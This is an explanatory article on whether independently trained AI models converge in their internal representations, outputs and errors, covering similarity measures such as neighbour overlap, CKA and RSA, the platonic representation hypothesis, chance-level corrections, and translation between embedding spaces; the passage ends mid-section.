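# Convergence of representations and outputs across independently trained AI models

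## What it means for two AI models to be alike

AI laboratories train their models separately, each with its own staff, computers and choice of data, yet the models often turn out alike. They organise information in similar ways, give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer, and make some of the same mistakes. Researchers call this convergence. The main practical question is whether ten labs that each build a strong model produce ten distinct models or something close to ten copies of one.

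Anyone who puts a medical case to several models, or has one model check another's work, relies on the models to differ. Ten answers are little more useful than one if the models that produced them all share the same tendencies. Anyone can also get ten answers by running a single model ten times, so consulting models from ten different labs is only useful if it adds variety beyond what repeated runs provide. It therefore helps to know how a model is made and where differences can arise.

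### From random numbers to an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During pretraining, the network receives text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and at every point computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

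Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then have it produce several answers to the same request. Human judges or another model pick the best one, and the developers adjust the weights to favour answers like it. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they can also reward correct solutions directly. Most of a model's broad knowledge comes from pretraining, but much of what a user notices, such as the tone, the length and the kind of advice, depends on post-training. Two labs could therefore build quite different assistants from near-identical base models, or very similar assistants from different base models.

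A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the same request can still produce different answers. The network computes a probability for each possible next token. Separate software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

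Ten runs of one model all sample from the same distribution. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, but it doesn't change how the model ranks the possible next tokens at a given step. A different model may rank them differently, which is the main reason to hope for more variety from ten labs' models than from ten copies of one model.

### What "independently trained" leaves in common

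Independently trained models vary in how much their training differs. In the closest case, a researcher trains the same network on the same data twice and changes only the random starting weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues compared image classifiers of this sort in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt compared ten copies of BERT, an early Google language model, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). The copies' pretraining runs differed only in the random seed.

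Models from different labs have much less in common. Each lab draws its own starting weights, filters its own data, chooses its own model size, and writes or buys its own post-training material. But the labs take much of their text from the same public web, mostly use the same basic architecture (the transformer), and read one another's published methods. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI systems are growing more homogeneous in both architecture and capability.

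"Independent" here means that the models were trained in separate runs. It does not imply statistical independence, because the models may share training data or design. Similarly, two thermometers from separate factories will make the same error if both factories use the same faulty design.

What a resemblance shows also depends on how differently the two models were trained. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that two models trained on the same data may be alike because both picked up quirks of that data. A resemblance between models trained on different data is better evidence that both have captured something about the world behind the data, and a resemblance between a model trained only on text and one trained only on images is better still.

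### Three ways of being alike

Two AI models can be alike internally or in what they produce. Inside a model, each input passes through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, one for every artificial neuron in that layer. This list, a vector, is the layer's representation of the input. One can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where similar inputs tend to be close together. In Quanta Magazine's example, the point for "dog" is fairly near "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from "molasses". A whole sentence can also have a representation. Huh and colleagues, for instance, represent a picture caption by averaging the vectors of all its tokens.

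Two models have similar representations when they arrange the same inputs in similar ways, so that inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

Likeness of answers concerns open-ended prompts, meaning those with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a short story or a name for a bakery. Any two models that can multiply will answer 56 to seven times eight because that is the correct answer, but two models that both set a short story in a lighthouse have agreed on something the prompt did not require.

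Two models are alike in their errors when they give the same wrong answers. Researchers usually measure this by taking the questions that both models get wrong and counting how often the wrong answers match. Some matches happen by chance. A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. If two models both miss 100 such questions and choose the same wrong option on 70, their match rate of 0.70 should be compared with 0.33. Every measure of likeness needs a null baseline like this, which is the score it gives when the likeness in question is absent.

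Two models can have similar representations, give similar answers or make the same mistakes, and each kind of likeness can occur without the others. Suppose two models represent animals almost identically, with the wolf close to the dog and the fox, and far from the jellyfish. A park service asks both what to investigate about a shrinking wolf population. One model recommends using collars to track the wolves' movements, and the other recommends surveying their droppings for disease. The models also make different mistakes about wolves, with one getting the length of a pregnancy wrong and the other the size of a territory, so a user would notice little similarity between them.

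Two models might both suggest "Bubbles" as a name for a goldfish, even though one represents goldfish as similar to carp and trout and the other as similar to hamsters and budgerigars. The name is so common for goldfish that either representation will lead to it, and the two models may still fail on different exam questions. Another pair might both name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a common mistake in human writing, but have different internal representations and write short stories that have nothing in common.

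The technical literature supports the separation between internal and outward likeness. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys measures of both, mainly for networks that sort inputs into classes, and concludes that we cannot generally expect models that are alike in one way to be alike in the other. Dissimilar representations can produce similar outputs, and models that agree on easy inputs may disagree on unfamiliar ones. However, when two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the last step from representation to output accounts for the whole difference. The two wolf experts must therefore differ somewhere. They can represent animals similarly in the middle layers and diverge in the later ones, where the computation turns to what advice to give, so a researcher who looks only at the middle layers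 will find them alike.

Internal similarity can also mislead because two models can group inputs in the same way but label the groups differently. For example, one model might label every cat "cat" and every dog "dog", while another swaps the two labels. Both separate the animals perfectly, so a measure that compares only the groupings would give the pair the highest possible similarity score, even though their answers are always opposite.

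### Comparing numbers that do not correspond

Comparisons look only at the grouping because the numbers themselves have no common meaning across models. Neuron 512 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 512 in another, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and two models may not even have the same number of neurons. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that one can mix a layer's activations by any reversible linear transformation, undo the mixing in the weights of the next layer, and get a network with exactly the same output. Two networks could therefore behave identically even if their vectors looked unrelated when compared number by number.

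Researchers get around this by comparing relations between inputs. They feed the same inputs to both models, measure how close every input lies to every other within each model, and compare the two patterns. (To compare a text model with an image model, they give one the captions and the other the matching pictures.) Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Neuroscientists had already used the same method to compare brains, where matching one person's neurons to another's is just as hard. The 2013 review *Representational geometry* explains that comparing two tables of distances makes this matching unnecessary. Other researchers instead join part of one network to part of another and test whether the hybrid works.

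**Neighbour overlap**, also known as the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, is the simplest of the measures based on relations. For each input, list its k closest neighbours in model A and its k closest in model B, and find the share that the lists have in common. Then average over all n inputs:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in model A, B(i) is the same set in model B, and the bars denote the number of members the two sets share. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose k = 2, and the wolf's nearest neighbours are the dog and the fox in model A but the dog and the coyote in model B. The sets share one animal out of two, so the wolf's overlap is 1/2.

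Suppose model A's space has two dimensions, with the wolf at (0, 0), the dog at (1, 0), the fox at (0, 1.2), the coyote at (−2, 0.5) and the jellyfish at (0, 10). Model B has the same layout, except that the fox and the coyote are swapped.

| Animal | Two nearest in model A | Two nearest in model B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, fox | dog, coyote | 1/2 |
| Dog | wolf, fox | wolf, coyote | 1/2 |
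| Fox | wolf, dog | wolf, coyote | 1/2 |
| Coyote | wolf, fox | wolf, dog | 1/2 |
| Jellyfish | fox, coyote | coyote, fox | 1 |

The average is 3/5, or 0.6, which is only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. If the two models were unrelated, each of an animal's k neighbours in model A would have a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in model B, because B's list contains k of the n − 1 other animals. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves formally. With five animals and k = 2, this is 2/4, or 0.5.

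Real experiments use far longer lists. Huh and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues both used k = 10 and 1,024 captioned pictures, for which the score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.1 is therefore ten times the chance level, but it still means that nine out of ten neighbours differ, and giving only one of these descriptions would mislead readers.

Neighbour overlap ignores the order of the k nearest neighbours, their distances, and everything outside the nearest k. The jellyfish is not close to any other animal in either model, but it still has two nearest neighbours in each, and it earned a perfect score because they are the same two. Huh and colleagues chose the measure partly because it leaves out distant pairs. They argue that it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are.

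**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, does count such pairs. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. In its standard linear form, the calculation first shifts each model's vectors so that every neuron's average over the inputs is zero. For each pair of inputs it then takes the dot product of their two vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up), which is large and positive when the vectors are long and point the same way. This gives one table per model, K for model A and L for model B, with a row and a column for every input. CKA measures how well the tables match:

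CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

The sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 when one model's arrangement is a rotated, mirrored or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's.

For the five animals, CKA is 0.98, while neighbour overlap is 0.6. Nearly all of the CKA score comes from the jellyfish. Both models place it far from the other animals, so the largest entries in both tables agree, and the models' disagreement about the fox and the coyote barely affects the score. Without the jellyfish, CKA drops to 0.36.

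The same thing happens with directions in the space. A set of representations typically varies a lot along a few directions and a little along many others. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA gives each direction a weight that grows with the square of its variance. If two models match perfectly along one direction with a variance of 10 and have nothing in common along ten others with a variance of 1 each, half of their total variation is unshared, but their CKA is still 100/110, or 0.91.

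Ding and colleagues showed that directions in which a representation varies little can still carry important information. They deleted the directions of variation in BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of them before the CKA difference from the original exceeded the difference between two BERT models that differ only in random seed. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the representations to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A representation can therefore keep a high CKA similarity to the original after losing most of its usefulness, at least on this task.

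**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience and is closely related to CKA. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), the main difference is that RSA compares distances between inputs, while CKA compares dot products. Researchers usually list the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model, rank each list from shortest to longest, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A score of 1 means both models put all the pairs in the same order, and unrelated orders give a score around 0.

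RSA uses only the ranks of the distances, so it ignores how much longer one distance is than another. This reduces the influence of the jellyfish but doesn't remove it. The five animals score 0.83, and the four others score 0.26 without the jellyfish. RSA also weights every pair of inputs equally, and in a long list almost all pairs are far apart. For example, 1,024 inputs form 523,776 pairs, of which at most 10,240, or 2%, join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two models could therefore disagree about which inputs are close neighbours and still get a high RSA score, as long as they agreed on the broad layout, with animals in one region and machinery in another.

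*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measures of which inputs are neighbours from measures that depend on numerical similarities or distances, such as CKA and RSA. The choice of measure can determine whether two models count as alike, as it does in the example of the five animals. The size of the networks may also affect the result by inflating some of the raw scores.

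## The case that internal representations converge

Huh and colleagues at MIT claim that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when they train towards different objectives, on different datasets and on different kinds of data, such as text and images. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis. They use "statistical model of reality" to mean a model of how likely the events behind the data are to occur together.

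The hypothesis makes four claims that could be true or false separately: that models have similar representations, that the similarity grows as models become more capable, that it is heading towards an end point, and that the end point reflects the world rather than, say, the quirks of a popular dataset. Experiments can show the first two, but Huh and colleagues rely mostly on theory for the last two.

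The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of the objects behind them. In the analogy, training data are shadows of the world. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects reality.

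*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more cautious reading, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Similarity alone can't establish more than that, because two models might have learned the same spurious correlation.

### Matching parts in separate networks

The idea that separate networks learn the same things is older than the hypothesis. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most closely across a large set of photographs. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core of features, but each also had some with no counterpart in the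 others.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models with different architectures, some built to recognise pictures and others to generate them. It typically found around 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands and outlines.

Huh and colleagues also point to stitching experiments, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connector. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on pictures of objects to one trained on pictures of scenes, and the hybrid still worked well. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

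### Two experiments

Huh and colleagues first tested whether more capable vision models are more alike. They collected 78 models, ranging from large vision transformers to one untrained network. Most were small convolutional networks, an older design, each trained on a different set of images.

The researchers measured capability with 19 image-classification tasks. They trained a simple classifier on each model's representations and counted a task as solved if the model achieved at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by capability and calculated the average neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 pictures of places and the ten nearest neighbours of each. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another.

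However, the models differed in training data as well as capability. Many of the small networks were trained on computer-generated images, and a network trained without photographs may well be both bad at ordinary image tasks and unlike other networks. The strong models may therefore be alike partly because they were trained on similar photographs.

The second experiment avoids much of this problem by comparing models that learned from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and varied in size, and the vision models had been trained in five different ways. Because nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the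 highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting ordinary web text arranged the captions more like the vision models arranged the pictures, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models' arrangements were also more similar to those of the language models. In a related comparison of more recent language models, those most similar to the vision model DINOv2 tended to do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

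One of the vision models, CLIP, had an advantage because it learned to match pictures with captions. It resembled the language models more than the other vision models did, and the resemblance decreased after further training on image classification alone. DINOv2 is a better test of convergence because it learned from images without any text.

The trend also depends on the measure. When Huh and colleagues tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. When they varied the number of neighbours in a related measure, the trend was clearest for small numbers. The experiments therefore support convergence on which inputs are close neighbours, but provide much less evidence about the layout as a whole. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the hypothesis is about a strong form of agreement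 but is supported only by evidence of a weak form.

### Reading a score of 0.16

The best pairs of language and vision models reached a neighbour overlap of only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with noise making up the rest, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

The score expected by chance is about 0.01, and keeping the best of many layer pairs raises it only slightly. Two models with 30 layers each form 900 layer pairs, and if the neighbours were random, the highest of the 900 scores would be roughly 0.014. The observed score is more than ten times that, so the similarity is real. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in their 2026 re-test that it survives a correction for both chance and the choice of layers.

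But a score of 0.16 also means that a picture and its caption share, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Some of the gap comes from the captions. If a caption reads "The town hall in 1910", a language model can't place it near other pictures of red-brick buildings, because the caption doesn't mention bricks. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths. The longer versions gave higher scores. No one knows what two perfect models would score on the Wikipedia captions, so it is hard to say how far 0.16 falls short.

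The choice of data may also make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions contain similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago warned that a result on one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one. Isola replied that he is more interested in cases where models converge than in cases where they may not, because scientists look for universals. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but someone who wants to know how different two models are also needs the cases where they may not converge.

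### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models should become more alike.

**More tasks leave fewer workable solutions.** A model that only has to sort animals into dangerous and harmless ones could represent a wolf and a box jellyfish almost identically. If it must also predict where they live and what they eat, it has to represent them differently. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that can do many tasks. Predicting web text amounts to many tasks at once because the text covers so many subjects.

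*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It compares networks trained on one, two or three tasks, using only pairs with no task in common. Networks trained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than those trained on one, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The paper describes this as partial evidence because the effect wasn't tested across architectures.

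The argument is flawed because having fewer solutions doesn't necessarily make them similar. Tasks directly constrain only a network's outputs, and a reversible mixing of a layer's activations can change their arrangement without changing those outputs. The number of tasks alone therefore can't force two models to have the same geometry.

**Larger models are more likely to reach a shared optimum.** If there is a single best representation for a given objective, small networks may be unable to express it, so each learns a different approximation. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Their representations should therefore be more similar, even if their architectures differ.

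This assumes that a single best representation exists and that different objectives lead to similar ones. Extra capacity may also leave models more room for peculiarities. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted the matching neurons in pairs of language models with between 40 thousand and 2 million neurons. The number of matching neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At that rate, a model with 50 times as many neurons has only 7 to 15 times as many matching ones, so their share of the total falls to less than a third of what it was. The result shows that larger models can gain shared features while a growing share of their neurons represents features with no clear match elsewhere. It doesn't refute convergence, because two networks can arrange inputs similarly without having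 matching neurons.

**Networks favour simple solutions.** Large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but Huh and colleagues argue that they tend to find simple solutions, partly because developers add penalties for complexity and partly because of how networks learn even without them. If this tendency strengthens with size, large models should settle on the same few simple solutions. Different internal arrangements can give the same output, but by this argument models should still converge on the simplest one.

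*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) disputes that ordinary training produces such tidy results. Its hypothesis is that training tends to split what should be one piece of knowledge into redundant fragments, which then become entangled with unrelated ones. If so, a model could perform well even though its internal representations are disorganised and idiosyncratic, and making it larger wouldn't necessarily fix this.

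Simplicity also depends on the architecture, so models might converge on what is simple for a transformer rather than on what is true of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so some similarity is evidently present before training. The result also depends on the measure, since Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks, and larger untrained networks did not tend to have more.

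### From events to a shared similarity structure

Huh and colleagues support the idea of a common end point with a mathematical argument. They show that in an idealised world, under certain conditions, a model that learns only from images and one that learns only from text must arrive at the same similarities between the things they represent.

The argument starts with a sequence of separate events that follow an unknown probability distribution. A model receives only observations of these events, such as pixels or words. Events and observations match one-to-one, so each event always produces the same observation and different events produce different ones.

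Some events tend to happen close together. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations, taken near each other in time or space, are a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how common each is overall. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The denominator is the probability of the pair if the two observations were independent. PMI is therefore zero for independent observations, positive for those that occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative for those that occur together less often.

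Imagine a world of coloured dots, of which 20% are red, 20% orange and 60% blue, and where similar colours tend to be next to each other. Pick a dot and then one of its neighbours. Using logarithms to base 2, the PMI values might be as follows:

| First and second dot | Probability if unrelated | Actual probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.17 |
| red, orange | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |
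| red, blue | 0.12 | 0.03 | −2 |
| blue, blue | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

(Orange behaves just like red, with a PMI of 1.17 with itself and −2 with blue.)

The next part of the argument is a learner that predicts which observations occur together. It sees pairs of dots, half of them real neighbours and half picked independently, and judges which kind each pair is. A red and an orange dot turn up with probability 0.08 among the real neighbours and 0.04 among the independent pairs, so the best judgement is odds of 2 to 1 that they are neighbours. The base-2 logarithm of these odds is 1, which is exactly the pair's PMI. For red and blue, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.12, so the odds are 1 to 4 and the logarithm is −2.

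Researchers call this a contrastive learner. The version in the argument represents each observation as a vector and uses the dot product of two vectors to estimate the log odds. With enough data and perfect training, the dot products therefore equal the PMI values plus a single constant. Some tables of PMI values have no vectors with the right dot products. Such vectors exist for the three colours if 1 is added to every entry, and Huh and colleagues prove that they exist in general if the world is smooth enough, a condition they describe as somewhat strict.

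The same argument applies when two learners receive different kinds of observation. Suppose a second learner receives words instead of dots, with "red" for every red dot, "orange" for every orange one and "blue" for every blue one. Because the words correspond one-to-one to the events, "red" and "orange" occur next to each other exactly as often as red and orange dots do. The probabilities are the same for both learners, so the PMI values and the learned similarities are too. The added constant doesn't affect the distances between vectors, and centring removes it from the dot products. In this ideal world, both neighbour overlap and CKA would equal 1.

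The argument depends on the one-to-one assumption, which gives the dots and the words the same probabilities as the events. If the language has only one word, "warm", for both red and orange, the text learner must put them at the same point, while the image learner keeps them apart. The PMI of "warm" and "blue" is still −2, so the text learner keeps the broad layout but loses the distinction between red and orange. The argument also fails if the same event can produce different observations, for example if speakers choose at random between "red" and "crimson".

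Real images and text do not correspond one-to-one with events or with each other. Huh and colleagues note that words may not capture a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. For such cases, they suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which two models can become similar only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. The higher scores for longer captions fit this version. The weaker hypothesis is more plausible, but it no longer predicts a single representation for all models.

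The learner in the proof also differs from the models in the experiments. It judges pairs, whereas most language models predict the next token from everything before it. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that these models also learn which things occur together, but their proof doesn't cover next-token prediction.

They tested the idea on real colours. From a set of small photographs, they calculated the PMI of colours that appear within four pixels of each other, and used it to arrange the colours in space. They did the same with the similarities that two text-trained models assign to 20 colour words. The arrangements roughly matched each other and a standard map of how people perceive colours. Colours are a favourable case, with few items and a simple structure. They also present PMI as just one candidate for what models converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*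 (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on what the common representation is.

### Where the authors expect less convergence

Huh and colleagues limit the hypothesis to systems that have to perform well at many tasks. A program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that don't reflect reality in general. They also acknowledge that models may be alike partly because the people who build them share goals, preferences and hardware.

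*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reported in 2024 that convergence had not reached the same level in every field, citing robotics, where data are scarce and expensive. Supporting evidence has since come from the sciences. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal...* reports that MIT researchers compared 59 scientific models and found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models that simulate how atoms interact. All of these models represent physical matter, so the findings extend the hypothesis to new kinds of data but don't show that models specialized in unrelated subjects resemble each other.

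### Translating between models without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to match the points in one arrangement to those in the other using only the shapes of the two arrangements. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector so that a computer can search or sort passages by meaning. Their result is the strongest later support for the hypothesis, at least for text.

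One embedding model encoded a million short passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, and another model encoded a different million from the same collection. The translator, vec2vec, received only the two sets of vectors. The sets had no passages in common, and vec2vec had no access to the model that had produced the vectors to be translated.

During training, a second network learned to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learned to make them harder to distinguish. The training also pushed the translator to return a vector close to its starting point when translating it into the other space and back, and to keep similar vectors similar after translation. Jha and colleagues tested these components on one pair of models, and removing any one of them reduced the translator's accuracy to zero.

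Researchers tested vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's, by translating the vector of a new passage and checking which of 8,192 real vectors in the other model's space was closest. A random guess would be right about once in 8,000 tries. Three of the five main models had the same underlying network, BERT, and their vectors could be matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs are weak evidence. For models built on different networks, accuracy was 0% without translation and between 82% and 100% with vec2vec, depending on the pair. With Qwen, a much larger model, vec2vec's accuracy was about 90% among 1,024 candidates.

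These results show that the two sets of vectors had a similar enough overall structure to identify individual passages, which a neighbour-overlap score can't show. The translator had no matching passages to learn from, so it could rely only on that structure. The similarity need not be exact, because vec2vec is a neural network and can bend one space to fit the other. The translations also preserved meaning well enough to pose a security risk. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues could recover information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails using only the translated vectors.

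The conditions were favourable because all the models were trained to place passages with similar meanings close together, and both sets of vectors came from the same collection of English text. Jha and colleagues limit their stronger version of the hypothesis to models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. On medical records, which are very different from the training text, the translators' accuracy between models built on different networks fell to between 1% and 60%. With CLIP, whose training had included images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

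The method also needs a lot of data, and its results vary between training runs. For one pair of models, reducing one of the two sets of vectors from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy only from 92% to 81%, but reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%. The main results come from the best of several training runs. In a separate check with a fixed amount of training, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for two related models, compared with 3 of 15 for two unrelated models. Those three runs show that a translation between the unrelated models exists, and the failed runs don't show that the spaces differ, because this kind of training is known to be unstable.

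## What stricter measurements leave of that convergence

A similarity score can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. It can also change with the number of inputs compared, and with whether it measures only which inputs are close together or also how close they are. Three papers from 2026 each address one of these problems. All three re-examine Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, starting from the same 1,024 captioned pictures. They narrow the claim of convergence, but mostly for comparisons of text with images, which matter less for the question of how different two labs' language models are.

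### Why bigger models score higher by chance

Gröger and colleagues show that two models can get a high CKA score even if they have nothing in common. CKA compares two tables of dot products, one for each model, and the diagonal of each table contains the dot product of every input with itself. These diagonal entries are always positive, so they match in any two models, and the score depends heavily on how much of the table's total they make up.

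Suppose two models have 100 neurons each and represent the same 10 inputs with random values of 1 and −1. The dot product of an input with itself is 100. The dot product of two different inputs is a sum of 100 terms that mostly cancel out, leaving about 10 or −10. Each model's table of dot products therefore has 10 diagonal entries of 100 and 90 other entries of about ±10. The diagonal adds 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 to the numerator of the CKA formula. The other entries add almost nothing, because their signs in one table are unrelated to their signs in the other. The denominator is about 10 × 100² + 90 × 10² = 109,000, so the CKA is about 0.92 even though the two models' representations are random and unrelated.

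With 10 neurons instead of 100, the same calculation gives 0.53. With 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs, it gives 0.09, because the other entries now far outnumber the diagonal ones. The chance score depends on the ratio of the layer's width d (its number of neurons) to the number of inputs n. For random values like these, it is roughly d/(n + d), which is nearly proportional to d/n when d is much smaller than n.

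In the comparison of language and vision models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Random values would give a CKA of about 0.16 at the bottom of that range and 0.89 at the top. Real layers vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance scores are lower, but those scores still tend to rise with width. The bias also affects models that have some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models have a true CKA of 0.25, for example, the measured value can approach 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays the same. Among vision models from the same family, which differ in width but not in training data or method, they also found that the chance level rose with the models' combined width.

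Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. RSA avoids it too, since it leaves out each input's distance to itself and its chance level stays close to zero.

Depth creates a separate bias, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers. Suppose unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores were independent, the best of the 144 pairs in two 12-layer models would be about 0.15, and the best of the 2,304 pairs in two 48-layer models would be about 0.17. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it always favours deeper models, which also tend to be wider. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) raises a further objection, that a single best score hides where in the two models the similarity arises.

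### Correcting for chance by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, compute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the best, just as in the real analysis. They repeat this a few hundred times and take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as the threshold τ. Shuffling doesn't change either model's width, depth or internal arrangement. It breaks only the link between the two models, so any score that remains is due to chance. They then rescale the real score s:

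corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

The correction leaves a perfect score at 1 and reduces any score that chance could easily produce to 0. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large models scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.625. The large models look much more alike, but both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language model's capability and the pair's score. A correlation near 1 means pairs with more capable language models score steadily higher, and one near 0 means there is no such trend.

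| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in adjustment for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA shrinks or disappears, but the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changes. A comparison of language models with video models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose replacing the platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

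Another test measured whether models agree on how close neighbours are. It used a version of CKA that responds only to inputs very near each other and is sensitive to their exact distances. The raw scores were close to 1, but after the correction the scores for most pairs of models were indistinguishable from chance. The models increasingly agree on which pictures or captions are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

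The correction weakens the original paper less than it may seem. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA, so language and vision models do have some overall similarity, but the correction removes most of the evidence that this similarity grows. Huh and colleagues based their case on neighbour overlap, and that result holds after the correction.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

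Correcting for chance can show that some similarity between models is real, but not what it consists of. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the remaining agreement is much coarser than the word "local" suggests. Alexei Efros, a co-author, had questioned the choice of data in the original study.

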